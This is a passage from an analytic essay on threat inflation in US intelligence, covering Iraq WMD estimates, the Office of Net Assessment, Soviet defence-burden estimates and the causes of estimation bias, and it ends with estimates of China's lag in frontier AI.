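The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported in July 2004 that most of the NIE's major judgements were either overstated or unsupported by the evidence. It named layering as one cause, meaning that analysts built new judgements on earlier ones without carrying forward the doubts. For example, if a conclusion requires four independent assumptions, each 80 per cent likely, the chance that all four are true is only 41 per cent. An analyst who treats each assumption as settled before adding the next will report the conclusion as nearly certain.

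The WMD Commission, which President George W. Bush appointed to investigate the failure, reported in March 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" about nearly all of Iraq's weapons. The chemical weapons judgement, as the commission described it, was a clear case of layering. Analysts saw tanker trucks of a type they associated with chemical weapons, inferred that Iraq was moving such weapons, and then inferred that it had started making them again. They also thought the truck activity was increasing. But American satellites had begun photographing the sites more often, so analysts would have seen more trucks even if the traffic had stayed the same.

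Neither inquiry found that officials had forced analysts to change their conclusions. Three Democratic senators on the committee objected that its report understated the pressure on the agencies before the war. The commission itself thought the atmosphere had discouraged scepticism. Both inquiries depended partly on the analysts' own accounts, and people may not admit, or even notice, that they wrote what their superiors wanted. The Curveball exchange suggests that some officials no longer thought the evidence could affect the decision. The inquiries also did not settle Kaufmann's accusation that the administration misused the estimates in public.

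Iraq is the best-documented case of overcorrection, because the commission traced the analysts' assumptions back to what they had missed before 1991. That earlier mistake gave analysts good reason to suspect, as several foreign governments did, that Iraq still had some old chemical shells, but it did not justify high confidence or preferring a weak explanation of the tubes to a strong one.

### Which mistakes people remember

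No published count appears to cover American estimates of all rivals, weapons and decades. Abbot Smith, a senior CIA estimator, helped review the accuracy of more than 200 estimates between 1955 and 1962. His *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* explains why he could still give only a vague answer when people asked how often the estimates were right. They contained about 25,000 judgements, many of them conditional or hedged, and some so easy that getting them right meant little. An American response to a warning could also prevent the predicted event. The CIA's *1967's Estimative Record*, a 1972 review of the agency's most important estimates from five years earlier, conceded that its choices about what to include were subjective.

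The narrower counts differ on whether estimates were too low or too high. The 1960s predictions that Wohlstetter examined were nearly all too low, while the CIA's forecasts of when new weapons would arrive after 1970 were mostly too high. *Debate Over U.S. Strategy A Mixed Record* (Aspin, 1980), written by a congressman who oversaw the intelligence agencies, found both kinds of error in forecasts of Soviet weapons.

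Garthoff's account of the 1950s shows how memory can distort the record. The two famous errors, the bomber and missile gaps, were both overestimates, but he also lists four underestimates of Soviet military strength and five other overestimates, including forecasts of submarines and aircraft carriers. None of these nine became a public issue, and few people remember them.

An overestimate can cause a scare while people still believe it, because officials and candidates can use it to demand action. An underestimate usually becomes known only after the rival has built the weapons, when people are already debating how to respond. Suppose a country makes 100 estimates that are too high and 100 that are too low, and that ten of the overestimates but only two of the underestimates become famous. A historian who studied only the famous cases would find that five out of six were too high, even though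 the full record was evenly split.

Some underestimates become famous, usually because they end in a shock. In 1962 the agencies unanimously judged that the Soviet Union probably would not put long-range missiles in Cuba, and historians have studied that mistake as closely as any scare. But a slow build-up that exceeds a forecast seldom causes a shock, so it is less likely to become famous. The well-known cases therefore help explain how threat inflation happens, but they are poor evidence of its frequency.

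## The Office of Net Assessment as a check on worst-case estimates

Most estimates that reached American presidents, whether they proved too high or too low, described only the rival's forces. This tends to alarm readers because it leaves out what their own side could do in response, and often the rival's difficulties as well.

The heavy land-based Soviet missiles that worried American planners in the 1970s are an example. According to the National Security Archive, former Soviet officials later said that Moscow had kept developing them partly because they were cheap to make and because Soviet geography made it hard to deploy submarines. American submarines had easy access to the open ocean. A reader who compared the two countries would have seen that the Soviet Union relied on missiles in silos, which satellites could find, partly because it had fewer good places to put its warheads. Someone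 who read only about Soviet forces could easily have taken the missiles as a sign of ambition. The comparison did not make the missiles any less destructive, but it made them weaker evidence of what Moscow wanted.

Net assessments make this kind of comparison. The senators who reviewed the Team B exercise asked for more of them in 1978, although the Pentagon already had a small office, the Office of Net Assessment, that worked almost entirely on them.

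### A dozen people outside the services

The Office of Net Assessment (ONA) resulted from a 1973 agreement between Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger, as Andrew Krepinevich, a former member of its staff, recounts in an essay published by the Hudson Institute, a research organisation in Washington. Its first director was Andrew Marshall, who had spent more than twenty years at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that did much of its early work for the Air Force. Marshall held the post from November 1973 to January 2015, according to the Office of the Secretary of War Historical Office's *Department of Defense Key Officials* (2026), an official directory. ("Secretary of War" has been a secondary title for the Secretary of Defense since 2025.)

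Marshall advised the secretary and his deputy directly, so no armed service could edit his conclusions, and he had no weapons programme to defend. Even in its last years the office had only about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million, according to CNAS (2025), another Washington research organisation. It paid outside contractors for much of its research. It often looked twenty years ahead or more, while the NIEs on Soviet strategic forces in the mid-1970s looked about ten years ahead.

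In 1972, before he moved to the Pentagon, Marshall wrote that a net assessment should diagnose a competition without recommending how many weapons to buy. His assessments usually began with trends, because figures for both sides over many years show whether a gap is opening or closing. He then looked for asymmetries, meaning differences that make like-for-like comparisons misleading. NATO did not need a tank for every Soviet tank, for example, because it could also use aircraft and anti-tank missiles.

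Marshall also wanted to know how the Soviets measured the balance, because they would use their own calculations to decide whether to risk a war, and Soviet staff officers did not use American formulas. Finally, an assessment identified the uncertainties that mattered most, such as whether the Soviet Union's East European allies would fight.

Net assessment compares the two sides directly, which makes it harder to combine worst-case assumptions without noticing. An analyst who assumes that every Soviet division will have enough fuel and ammunition has to explain why American divisions might run short.

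### The Soviet defence burden

One of the office's longest arguments was with the CIA, over the share of Soviet national output that went to the armed forces, known as the defence burden. Nobody could simply look it up, because the defence budget that Moscow published was far too small to pay for the forces that satellites could see. CIA analysts therefore counted the forces, estimated what each part of them cost, and divided the total by their own estimate of Soviet output:

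burden = (forces × cost per unit) / national output

In the early 1970s the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union spent 6 to 8 per cent of its output on defence. Marshall and Schlesinger thought the figure was too low, and a rough comparison with the United States shows why they might have been suspicious. Suppose American output is 100 and the United States spends 6 of it on defence. The CIA thought the Soviet economy was a little over half as large, say 55, and that Soviet forces would cost at least as much as American ones at American prices. Spending 6 out of 55 is about 11 per cent. The burden could be much lower only if Soviet arms factories were far more efficient than the rest of the Soviet economy. The CIA had in effect assumed that they were, and an analyst who looked only at Soviet figures could have missed how much the estimate depended on that assumption.

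The CIA raised its estimate to between 11 and 13 per cent after receiving new information that Soviet weapons cost many more roubles than it had believed. The revision helped bring about the Team B exercise. But a burden can double for different reasons, as these invented figures show.

| Case | Forces | Cost per unit | National output | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 100 | 0.6 | 1,000 | 6% |
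| The forces are larger | 200 | 0.6 | 1,000 | 12% |
| The weapons cost more | 100 | 1.2 | 1,000 | 12% |
| The economy is smaller | 100 | 0.6 | 500 | 12% |

The rival has more to fight with only if its forces are larger than the analysts thought. If its weapons cost more or its economy is smaller than they thought, its existing forces are no larger, and it will find it harder to add to them.

A government that spends an eighth of its output on arms while its people queue for food presumably wants those arms badly, which is some evidence about its intentions. Spending at that level also suggests that it cannot keep up the effort indefinitely. The revised estimate of the military burden could therefore reasonably alarm an official worried about the next five years and reassure one planning for the next twenty.

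Marshall came to believe that even the CIA's revised figures were too low, partly because they left out indirect costs such as subsidies to allies and preparations to convert factories in wartime. He also took seriously the argument of Igor Birman, an émigré Soviet economist, that the Soviet economy was much smaller than the CIA thought. By the mid-1980s the CIA's estimate had reached 15 to 17 per cent, while Marshall thought the full burden was at least 20 per cent.

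Marshall therefore looked for ways to make the competition more expensive for Moscow. He argued that American bombers were worth having partly because they kept the Soviets spending heavily on air defences, which could not attack the United States. Unlike most American estimates, this reasoning took into account how a rival would react. It also let officials use evidence of Soviet weakness to argue for new American weapons, as they had used evidence of Soviet strength.

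The economist Franklyn Holzman pointed out a weakness in comparing the two sides in dollars. The CIA valued Soviet soldiers at American rates of pay, although most were conscripts who earned very little. If the Soviet Union had 4 million men under arms, an American military pay rise of $1,000 a year would have added about $4 billion to the estimated cost of its forces, even if those forces had not changed. The rough comparison above has the same problem, because American prices overstate the cost of an army that relies on cheap labour.

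James Noren, who analysed the Soviet economy for the CIA, argues that the agency's work "restrained a general tendency to exaggerate" the Soviet threat. Haines and Leggett summarise his paper in *Watching the Bear*. He and a co-author believed that American defence spending would have been much higher without the CIA's estimates of Soviet spending. Nobody can test this, and Noren was judging work he had helped to do. But the CIA's method at least tied claims about Soviet spending to forces that analysts had counted.

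Estimates of the Soviet defence burden still differed after the Cold War ended. In 1990 Gorbachev said that defence took 18 per cent of Soviet national income, but the Soviet definition of national income left out most services, so the share of total output would have been lower. Soviet leaders may not have known the true cost themselves, because the state set the prices that arms factories charged. Marshall was right that the CIA's early figure of 6 to 8 per cent was too low, but how far the burden exceeded the agency's later figures remains uncertain.

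### What Soviet officials said afterwards

Marshall also paid for a study that compared American beliefs about Soviet strategy with the memories of the people who had made that strategy. John Hines and colleagues at BDM, a Pentagon contractor, interviewed former Soviet officers, military analysts and specialists from the arms industry around the time the Soviet Union collapsed. They finished the study in 1995, and the National Security Archive later published it.

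Hines and his colleagues concluded that American analysts had tended to overestimate Soviet aggressiveness and underestimate how much the fear of nuclear war restrained Soviet leaders. One general remembered a 1972 command exercise at which Soviet leaders heard that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85 per cent of the country's industrial capacity. When Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, had to press a button, he trembled and asked his defence minister whether this was definitely an exercise.

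Nearly all the Soviet interviewees said they had believed the United States was preparing to strike first. Part of their evidence was the American Minuteman missile silos, which seemed to them poorly protected and too close together. They reasoned that missiles so easy to destroy must be meant for a first strike. Americans worried about the same silos because a Soviet attack might destroy them. An analyst who studied only one side's fears would have missed that both sides saw the missiles' vulnerability as a sign of danger from the other.

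The interviews also suggested that Americans had underrated the danger that Moscow would attack first because it believed an American attack was coming. American officials had come to think this unlikely, but Soviet leaders had not ruled it out. The study warned that American action in a crisis could have provoked such an attack. If this is right, Americans overestimated how much Soviet leaders wanted a war while underestimating the risk that they would start one out of fear.

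Hines and his colleagues also found that the arms industry, more than the high command, had driven the growth in the number of Soviet weapons. If so, analysts who inferred Soviet leaders' intentions from those numbers, as Team B did with the Backfire bomber, would have exaggerated how aggressive those intentions were. Marshall was not entirely persuaded that the industry had been so powerful. The officers interviewed had a reason to blame someone else for an expensive build-up. But the finding fits well with Podvig's account of how Soviet designers attached their existing projects to the response to SDI. The two sources are not wholly independent, because Hines's team interviewed Vitalii Kataev, whose papers Podvig used.

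### An office that raised its own alarms

The Hines study shows that Marshall was willing to pay for research that cast doubt on American threat assessments. His critics answer that other work from his office was alarmist. In 1999 ONA sponsored *Asia 2025*, a study whose participants imagined that a strong, stable China would constantly challenge the existing order in East Asia, and that a weak, unstable China could also be dangerous because its leaders might turn to military adventures abroad. Either prediction could be right, but if both strength and weakness count as threats, hardly any news from China could make it look less dangerous. Team B's account of Soviet aims had the same problem.

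The office's work also covered subjects other than China. In 2003 two consultants working for it described a scenario of sudden climate change in which storms would make some Dutch coastal cities unliveable by 2007. They properly labelled this worst case as extreme but plausible, but people still quoted it as a forecast. *The Observer*, a British newspaper, reported it as a secret warning of what was going to happen.

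Outsiders cannot easily tell how typical such studies were. The New York Times (2025) quoted Eliot Cohen, a political scientist and former State Department official, as writing that many of the office's products were highly classified and that some "went to only one or two consumers". Secrecy let Marshall tell a defence secretary that an American programme was failing without telling Moscow or the press. But it also means that outsiders cannot count how many of his office's forecasts came true, as Wohlstetter and the CIA's reviewers did for the official estimates.

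Krepinevich argues in the essay, which CNAS also published, that the office often went against accepted opinion and foresaw China's military challenge decades in advance. China has built a much larger and more modern force since 1999, so the warnings about it were not all inflated. But Krepinevich is sympathetic to the office, where he once worked, and he later led a research organisation that did work for it. A list of the office's successes also cannot show how many of its other warnings did not come true.

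His better argument is that someone in the Pentagon should study possibilities that everyone else neglects. The New York Times likewise noted that the office often took on high-risk research that others in the Pentagon were unlikely to do. Most such research will lead nowhere, which is acceptable if readers know they are getting a possibility and not a prediction.

The office's independence was also fragile. Because Marshall answered only to the secretary and his deputy, the armed services could not silence him, but he had little protection if a secretary lost interest. In 1997 Secretary William Cohen planned to move the office out of the Pentagon to the National Defense University, but dropped the plan after Marshall's admirers objected. The office also survived an attempt to cut it in 2013. Marshall's reputation protected it both times, but he retired just over a year after the second attempt.

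### The order of March 2025

James Baker, the second director, served until 13 March 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo ordering officials to reassign all the office's employees and cancel its contracts (Breaking Defense, *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists*, 2025). According to the Pentagon's announcement, *Secretary of Defense Directs Restructuring of the Office of Net Assessment* (2025), Hegseth also asked for a plan to rebuild the office in line with the department's priorities.

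Officially, the department closed the office because it needed to concentrate its resources on the most pressing problems. A month earlier, Senator Charles Grassley had accused the office of "egregious waste, fraud and abuse", according to Blaze Media's *Hegseth razing Pentagon think tank linked to Crossfire Hurricane*. Blaze Media, a conservative outlet, also thought the office had neglected its main task. Grassley had long objected to the office's contracts with Stefan Halper, an academic and former FBI informant in the investigation of Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, considered the closure partly political. Poor contract management and political opposition could both have contributed.

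According to the encyclopedia article *Office of Net Assessment*, Hegseth later restored the office with a smaller budget. The article cites a *Washington Post* report of 24 October 2025, and according to the headline of that report, he restored and downgraded the office. Yet in June 2026 the Office of the Secretary of War Historical Office still listed the director's post among former and disestablished positions, and named nobody after Baker. These accounts could both be correct if the office returned at a lower level, without a director who advises the secretary directly. It would then have lost much of its protection from the armed services.

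### When one's own side is poorly measured

Net assessment is most useful when the facts about the rival are roughly known and people disagree about what they mean. It would have weakened the case for the window of vulnerability even if the high estimates of Soviet missile accuracy had been correct, because a proper comparison would have included American submarines and bombers. But it could not have corrected those estimates. It also could not have settled whether there was a missile gap in 1960, when the agencies needed photographs of Soviet launch sites more than a better account of American forces.

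Comparing the two sides also brings in errors about one's own strength, which can give a planner reason to prepare for something worse. Suppose he wants to know the ratio of a rival's strength to his own, and his uncertainty about the rival has a spread of 0.5, in the sense used for the planner who had to guess at enemy missiles. If he knows his own strength exactly and thinks a shortfall nine times as bad as an excess, he should prepare for a ratio 1.9 times his best guess. A spread of 0.1 in his estimate of his own strength hardly changes this. But if that spread is also 0.5, and the errors are independent, he should prepare for about 2.5 times his best guess.

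Errors that affect both sides equally cancel out when the two are compared. If all missiles turn out to be a fifth less reliable in war than in tests, the ratio between the two forces stays the same. An analyst therefore gains most by measuring both sides with the same tests and the same allowance for failure. This is difficult when the analyst can test only one side's weapons. A government comparing its AI models with a rival's secret ones would have the same problem.

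Even a country's own weapons can be hard to measure, as the MX and the early missile defence tests showed. With a staff of a dozen, the Office of Net Assessment could not repeat such tests and had to rely on the services that ran them, which sometimes had an interest in the result.

The people who run a force know its breakdowns, missed training and shortages of spare parts in detail, but they see a rival's weapons mostly in parades and satellite photographs. If analysts counted every known American fault but assumed that Soviet weapons always worked, they would overestimate Soviet strength. Marshall's office could reduce this bias by looking for the Soviet equivalents of American problems. When it found no evidence either way, it still had to decide how many breakdowns to assume.

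## Who gains from a high estimate, and what the cases share

Many scholars blame high estimates on the interests of those who gained from them. The Air Force wanted bombers and missiles, companies wanted to build them, and presidents and candidates wanted votes. Andrew Marshall's office was unusual among the organisations that judged Soviet strength because it had no weapons programmes of its own to defend. Other scholars blame high estimates on the way people think.

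Threat inflation may need less explanation than critics suppose. *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear* (Thrall and Cramer, 2009) describes a view common among realists, who explain foreign policy by the insecurity of states. On this view, leaders can never be sure what a rival intends, so they often have little choice but to focus on the worst case, and what later looks like inflation usually results from poor information. If this is right, estimates should be furthest off when information is scarce, especially after a surprise, and should get better as evidence improves. Other explanations are needed when estimates stay high despite new evidence, or when people with the same evidence but different interests disagree.

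### Services and their analysts

Benjamin Friedman's essay for the Cato Institute explains why a military service would exaggerate some threats and ignore others. Each service develops around a particular way of fighting, and the officers who do the most essential work rise to run it. They emphasise threats that call for their way of fighting because these bring in money and public support. They are slower to emphasise a threat that needs a different kind of force, because responding to it would put other people in charge. The Coast Guard, for example, might hesitate to publicise terrorism if fighting it took crews away from harbour patrol. Friedman expects this tendency to be strongest in large organisations with a single purpose, such as the Air Force.

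Services that compete for the same money also have a reason to challenge each other's claims. Friedman notes, however, that each service's share of the defence budget has stayed about the same since the Kennedy administration. A service now gains more by enlarging the total than by disputing the threats another service emphasises. Two episodes loosely fit this account. In 1960 the Army and Navy forecast far fewer Soviet missiles than the Air Force did, but in 1976 the services' intelligence chiefs all took the more alarming view of Soviet aims. This is weak evidence, especially as one episode concerned numbers and the other intentions.

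Officials also have careers to protect. Rosenberg (2025), in *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, argues that they can suffer much more for doing too little about a threat than for doing too much. Stigler adds that a country which avoids exaggerating a threat achieves only a "quiet success" that nobody celebrates. Suppose a shortfall of missiles would be three times as harmful as an excess for the country, but nine times as harmful for the responsible official's career. The poorly informed planner whose best guess was 50 missiles should then prepare for 98 but will be tempted to prepare for 180.

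This explanation assumes that nobody punishes false alarms. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, point out that critics blame agencies for false alarms as well as misses. If so, analysts would probably try to avoid whichever mistake last got them into trouble, and estimates would swing between too high and too low. Wohlstetter thought estimates did swing this way, and those of Iraq in 1991 and 2002 followed that pattern.

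### Contractors and their districts

Friedman's account of industry relies on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that people seldom organise to win a small benefit that everyone will share, because each can leave the work to others. A large benefit for a few people is worth organising for. The Congressional Budget Office expected the MX missile, for example, to add $25.2 billion to American spending by 2000, or a little over $110 per American, about $5 a year. Hardly anyone would study Soviet guidance systems to save $5 a year, but a company hoping to build the missile had good reason to follow the debate.

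Friedman thinks defense contractors say little about threats in public because their bias is too obvious. Instead they lobby, contribute to campaigns and pay for studies by nominally independent analysts. He believes that local jobs influence Congress much more than donations do, and that members often seek those jobs without prompting. A member whose district has a base rarely questions the threat that justifies a colleague's base. Friedman quotes the congressman Les Aspin, who thought that many separate decisions of this kind had "the effect of a conspiracy without there ever being one".

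This theory predicts that spending will outlast the threat that justified it, but it is much less useful for predicting how high an estimate will be. Contractors did not supply the mistaken figure in any of the episodes described so far, so they probably influenced mostly what the government bought afterwards.

### Leaders and the public

In 1947 President Truman wanted money for Greece and Turkey, but Americans were tired of foreign commitments. Senator Arthur Vandenberg reportedly told him to "scare the hell out of the American people". In *War in Iraq*, Lawrence Freedman (2004) sees a "long tradition of overstatement" in efforts to prepare the public for sacrifice.

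Truman got his money, but then found the fear hard to control. According to Rosenberg, Republicans asked why he was not doing more against communism in China. In 1948 he approved aid to the Chinese Nationalists, which he had compared to "pouring money down a rat hole", to protect his programme for Europe. Exaggerating a threat does not always help a politician, either. In 2012 President Obama mocked his opponent, Mitt Romney, for calling Russia America's biggest geopolitical threat. Rosenberg thinks Romney suffered largely because he seemed to underrate terrorism, which voters feared more.

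In a democracy, open debate is supposed to expose claims like these. Kaufmann argues that debate failed to do so before the Iraq war partly because the Bush administration changed the question. Americans had been debating whether the United States could stop Saddam Hussein from attacking his neighbours, and most experts thought it could. In 2002 officials began asking whether he might attack Americans, perhaps through terrorists. Few people had settled views on this, and a politician who doubted the threat risked looking weak.

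Secrecy made the claims harder to challenge. Before Congress voted on the war in October 2002, the administration released part of the National Intelligence Estimate but withheld forty caveats and dissents. The State Department's objection to the nuclear claim was among them and stayed secret until July 2003. Kaufmann found that none of the more than 130 members of Congress who attended hearings between July and October 2002 questioned the administration's claims about Saddam's intentions or his supposed nuclear threat. Public support for an invasion rose from about 50 per cent in August 2002 to 66 per cent in March 2003.

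Some of that rise only restored support that had faded earlier. Ronald Krebs offered a competing explanation of the debate in *Selling the Market Short?* (Krebs and Kaufmann 2005). Kaufmann also overstated his case when he wrote that the errors did not come from the intelligence agencies. The forty caveats show that the public heard more certainty than the agencies had expressed, but the agencies themselves had expressed too much.

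### How power affects fear

People can also overestimate a rival without gaining anything by it. Thrall and Cramer describe a common error in which people attribute a rival's arms purchases to its hostile character but their own to their situation. People also tend to hold on to their beliefs. Garthoff reports that by the middle of 1946 American policymakers and intelligence agencies fully agreed that Soviet leaders believed in a historically destined conflict with the West. Most of the estimates discussed here came from agencies that had held this belief for a decade or more.

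Jeffrey Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgements by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives, accepting statements that were untrue. This supports a psychological explanation, though people can wrongly accept reassuring statements as well as alarming ones.

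The political scientist Caleb Pomeroy tested the idea that power makes people feel more threatened. Most theories of international relations assume the opposite. Pomeroy argues that people who feel powerful pay less attention to others and rely more on gut feeling and existing beliefs, which in international politics tend toward suspicion.

In both of Pomeroy's main experiments, people imagined leading a country whose neighbour was, or might be, developing nuclear weapons. Everyone read that there was a 10 per cent chance the neighbour would eventually use them to attack. Pomeroy randomly varied how powerful the participant's country was, and with it the chance that a strike on the nuclear sites would succeed. The chance of success was 90 per cent for a much stronger country, 10 per cent for an equal one and, in the American experiment, 5 per cent for a much weaker one.

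| Experiment | Groups compared | Effect of power on perceived threat | Effect on support for a strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 880 adults in Beijing, July 2021 | Much stronger and equal | +0.25 on a ten-point scale of threat | +0.26 on a ten-point scale |
| 1,434 adults in the United States, May 2024 | Much stronger and much weaker | +0.24 on a seven-point scale of the neighbour's aggressive intent | +1.21 on a ten-point scale |

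The effects on perceived threat are small, though unlikely to be due to chance. In Beijing, power had a larger effect on people who already thought other countries were hostile to China. In the American experiment, people leading the stronger country were also more confident in their judgement, saw the matter as more urgent and were more willing to take an immediate military risk.

Pomeroy treats these last three answers as signs of intuitive thinking, and he attributes the higher threat ratings to that thinking. But a careful person would also be more willing to strike early if the strike had a 90 per cent chance of working. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that power slightly raised perceived threat than that intuitive thinking was the reason. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, people on the stronger side saw less military threat.

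Pomeroy found the same pattern outside his experiments. In a 2020 survey of 245 members of the Russian elite, those who thought Russian power was growing saw more threat from the United States, NATO and Ukraine. He also found that in 142 million words of American diplomatic records from the Cold War, language about American strength was more closely associated with foreign threats than language about weakness was. These findings are correlations. In the survey, for example, nationalism might lead people both to admire Russia's power and to distrust the West.

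### The argument over China's military

*Threat Inflation and the Chinese Military* (Swaine, 2022) applies many of these ideas to the United States today. Michael Swaine wrote the report for the Quincy Institute, which favours a more restrained American foreign policy. He accepts that China tries to weaken American influence in some areas and sometimes breaks international rules. But he argues that officials, and even more often commentators outside government, use poor evidence and extreme language to portray China as bent on global domination. He thinks this weakens moderates in Beijing, diverts money from other needs and makes a war more likely.

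Swaine wants the United States to stop trying to regain military dominance in Asia and instead build forces that could deny China control of the nearby seas without causing a crisis to escalate quickly. He also suggests that leaders can exaggerate a threat even when their intelligence agencies describe it fairly accurately, which matches Kaufmann's view of Iraq.

Much of his general case rests on psychological research, and he concedes that common biases do not prove that any particular assessment is inflated. He also admits that people who cling to their beliefs could underestimate a threat as easily as overestimate it. He expects overestimates because of a "paranoid style" in American politics, which is a weak reason for ruling out underestimates.

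People who think the danger is understated reply that Americans were too hopeful about China for years. Swaine cites a 2018 article by Kurt Campbell and Ely Ratner, who later served in the Biden administration, on how Beijing had defied American expectations. He also criticises the scholar Sebastian Rosato, who argues that no state can be certain of another's intentions and that the balance of capabilities is a safer guide. Stigler quotes Frank Kendall, a senior Pentagon official, who said in 2014 that America's military edge was being "challenged in ways that I have not seen for decades".

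The best evidence for their side is the Pentagon's 2020 forecast of China's nuclear stockpile, which turned out to be much too low. That error seriously undermines the assumption that American estimates of China always run high. But it does not show that China wants to dominate the world, and Swaine's criticism is strongest on claims of that kind.

### The cases side by side

The table includes underestimates as well as the famous scares. The last column measures time from the mistaken estimate, or from when the belief behind it began.

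| Case | What analysts could count or see | What they had to infer | Who made the estimate | Who stood to gain | Error | What corrected it, and how long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet heavy bombers, 1956 | Aircraft, bases, factories | Future production | All agencies, with Air Force figures | Air Force | High, 3 to 5 times | Study of factories, under 3 years |
| Missile gap, 1957 | Missile tests, later launch sites | Plans for deployment | All agencies, Air Force usually highest | Air Force, opposition politicians | High, at least 35 times | Satellite photographs, under 4 years |
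| Soviet missiles, 1964 | Existing launchers | Final size of the force | All agencies | McNamara, who was resisting new weapons | Low, actual force 2 to 3 times larger | Counts of new silos, up to 6 years |
| Backfire bomber, 1976 | Aircraft, a growing factory | Production and purpose | Team B | Opponents of détente | High, about twice | Counts of aircraft, over 7 years |
| Missile accuracy, late 1970s | Missiles, test flights | Where warheads were aimed | All agencies | Supporters of the MX | Typical miss about a third too small | CIA revision for one missile, about 8 years; Soviet records, about 30 |
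| Beam weapon, 1975 | Buildings, hydrogen tanks | Purpose of the site | Air Force intelligence | Supporters of beam research | High, no such weapon | Visit to the site, about 17 years |
| Soviet biological weapons, after 1972 | Laboratories, an anthrax outbreak | Purpose and scale | All agencies | Nobody obvious | Low, most of the programme missed | A defector, about 17 years |
| Iraqi nuclear programme, before 1991 | Some of the sites | What the sites were for | All agencies | Nobody obvious | Low, by several years | Inspections after the war, about a year |
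| Iraqi weapons, 2002 | Tubes, trucks | Their use | Most agencies, over dissents | Officials who wanted a war | High, no stockpiles or revived nuclear programme | Invasion and search, about 2 years |
| Chinese warheads, 2020 | Missile silos | Warheads in storage, future production | Pentagon | Nobody obvious | Low, stockpile doubled in 2 years instead of 10 | Later Pentagon estimates, about 2 years |

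In nearly every case, whether the estimate was too high or too low, analysts saw something real but misjudged its purpose, its quality or what the rival would build next. The mobile laboratories in Iraq are an exception, because Curveball made them up.

New evidence, such as photographs, a defector or a visit, usually corrected these errors, and argument alone seldom did. The Army's intelligence chief was right in 1960 that the failure to find missile sites mattered, and the Energy Department's specialists were right about the aluminium tubes, but neither persuaded the other agencies. Errors about visible forces lasted between two and eight years, and the longer ones were forecasts that nobody could fully check until the forecast date. Errors about accuracy, beam weapons and biological weapons lasted eight years or more. Those about Iraq ended sooner only because Iraq lost two wars and outsiders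 could search it.

### Which explanations fit

Poor information explains most of the missile gap, because even the agencies that had no missiles to buy made estimates that were far too high. Bureaucratic interest explains the smaller differences between the services' estimates, and politics explains why voters heard so much about the gap.

The error about missile accuracy looks mainly psychological, because analysts probably saw the improved missiles they expected. Supporters of the MX then used the mistaken estimate, but there is no sign that they produced it. Bureaucratic interest only partly explains the beam weapon claim, since the Air Force's intelligence chief pressed it while the Defense Intelligence Agency, also part of the Pentagon, rejected it.

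The Iraq case of 2002 needs two explanations. The agencies overcorrected for what they had missed before 1991, and the administration then left their remaining doubts out of what it told the public. Team B's view of Soviet aims depended most on who was chosen to join it, and that choice was political even if the members were sincere.

None of the theories about who profits from high estimates can explain the 1960s, when even the Air Force forecast too few Soviet missiles. Pomeroy's theory also fits that decade badly, because American officials underestimated what Moscow would build even though they had just learned that they were far ahead. This does not directly refute his theory, since his experiments measured fear of a rival rather than forecasts of its arsenal. Mirror-imaging fits better because it can explain both the high bomber forecasts of the 1950s and the low missile forecasts of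 the 1960s. But because it can explain errors in both directions, nobody can use it to predict the next error without first working out what the analysts believe about their own country.

### When a low estimate was useful

Some people gain from low estimates. Friedman lists presidents who want to cut the military budget, end a war or move money to a newer threat. Companies may also play down a danger if the response would raise their taxes or close an export market. An official's interest in an answer does not make it false. Defense Secretary Gates was right when he denied the missile gap in 1960, even though his answer suited an administration trying to limit spending.

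A government that wants détente or an arms treaty also has a reason to see its rival as reasonable. Critics suspected the CIA of this bias in the 1970s, but its low missile forecasts dated mostly from the 1960s, and by the 1970s it was predicting that new Soviet weapons would appear sooner than they did. The Natural Resources Defense Council, which favoured arms control, had an interest in finding a weak laser at Sary Shagan in 1989. Its visitors published the laser's power, so anyone who distrusted them could check whether the laser could damage a satellite.

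### What ten cases cannot show

These cases cannot show how often estimates are too high, because most of them became known through a scandal or a shock. They also include only errors that somebody eventually discovered, so the table would omit a mistaken belief about a weapon that never appeared, in a country that never opened its archives.

Nearly all the estimates are American. The United States has powerful services that compete for money, a Congress that distributes bases and contracts, and an unusually large body of declassified records. The Soviet evidence suggests that officials there also exaggerated their rival's capability and that weapons designers profited, but this evidence comes largely from a few collections of papers and interviews. Pomeroy's Chinese and Russian participants broaden the psychological evidence, though none of them was producing an intelligence estimate.

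The column on who stood to gain deserves the most suspicion, because almost any estimate, high or low, helps somebody, and a historian who looks for a beneficiary afterward will usually find one. A fair test would involve recording each agency's interests before anyone knew the answer, then comparing the forecasts the agencies made from the same evidence. The missile forecasts of 1960 and 1961 come closest to such a test.

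## American estimates of Chinese AI, 2024 to 2026

American estimates of Chinese artificial intelligence (AI) suit such a test because nobody yet knows how the competition will turn out, and many of the people making the estimates have said which policies they want. The estimates mostly concern frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build many of them, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba build close competitors.

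Analysts usually express the difference between American and Chinese AI as a lag in months. If an American model reached a score in January and no Chinese model matched it until August, China was seven months behind on that test. Readers have no Chinese archive to consult, so they can check these estimates only against one another and against the models Chinese companies release.

### How far behind

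In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, thought it comparable to OpenAI's o1, which he said had come out about four months earlier. He put the American lead at three to six months and said Chinese companies were catching up "very, very fast", according to Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*. He repeated the estimate in June and warned against excessive regulation, as Alper reported in *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says* (2025). The White House then said he had meant only models, and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind, according to TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models*.

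By June 2026 Sacks had left his post and put the American lead at six to nine months. He still used it to argue against regulation, as Moriarty reported in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (2026). If China had been three to six months behind and catching up very fast, as Sacks had said earlier, it should have drawn level by then. His figures suggest that it had instead fallen further behind, unless he had changed what he was comparing.

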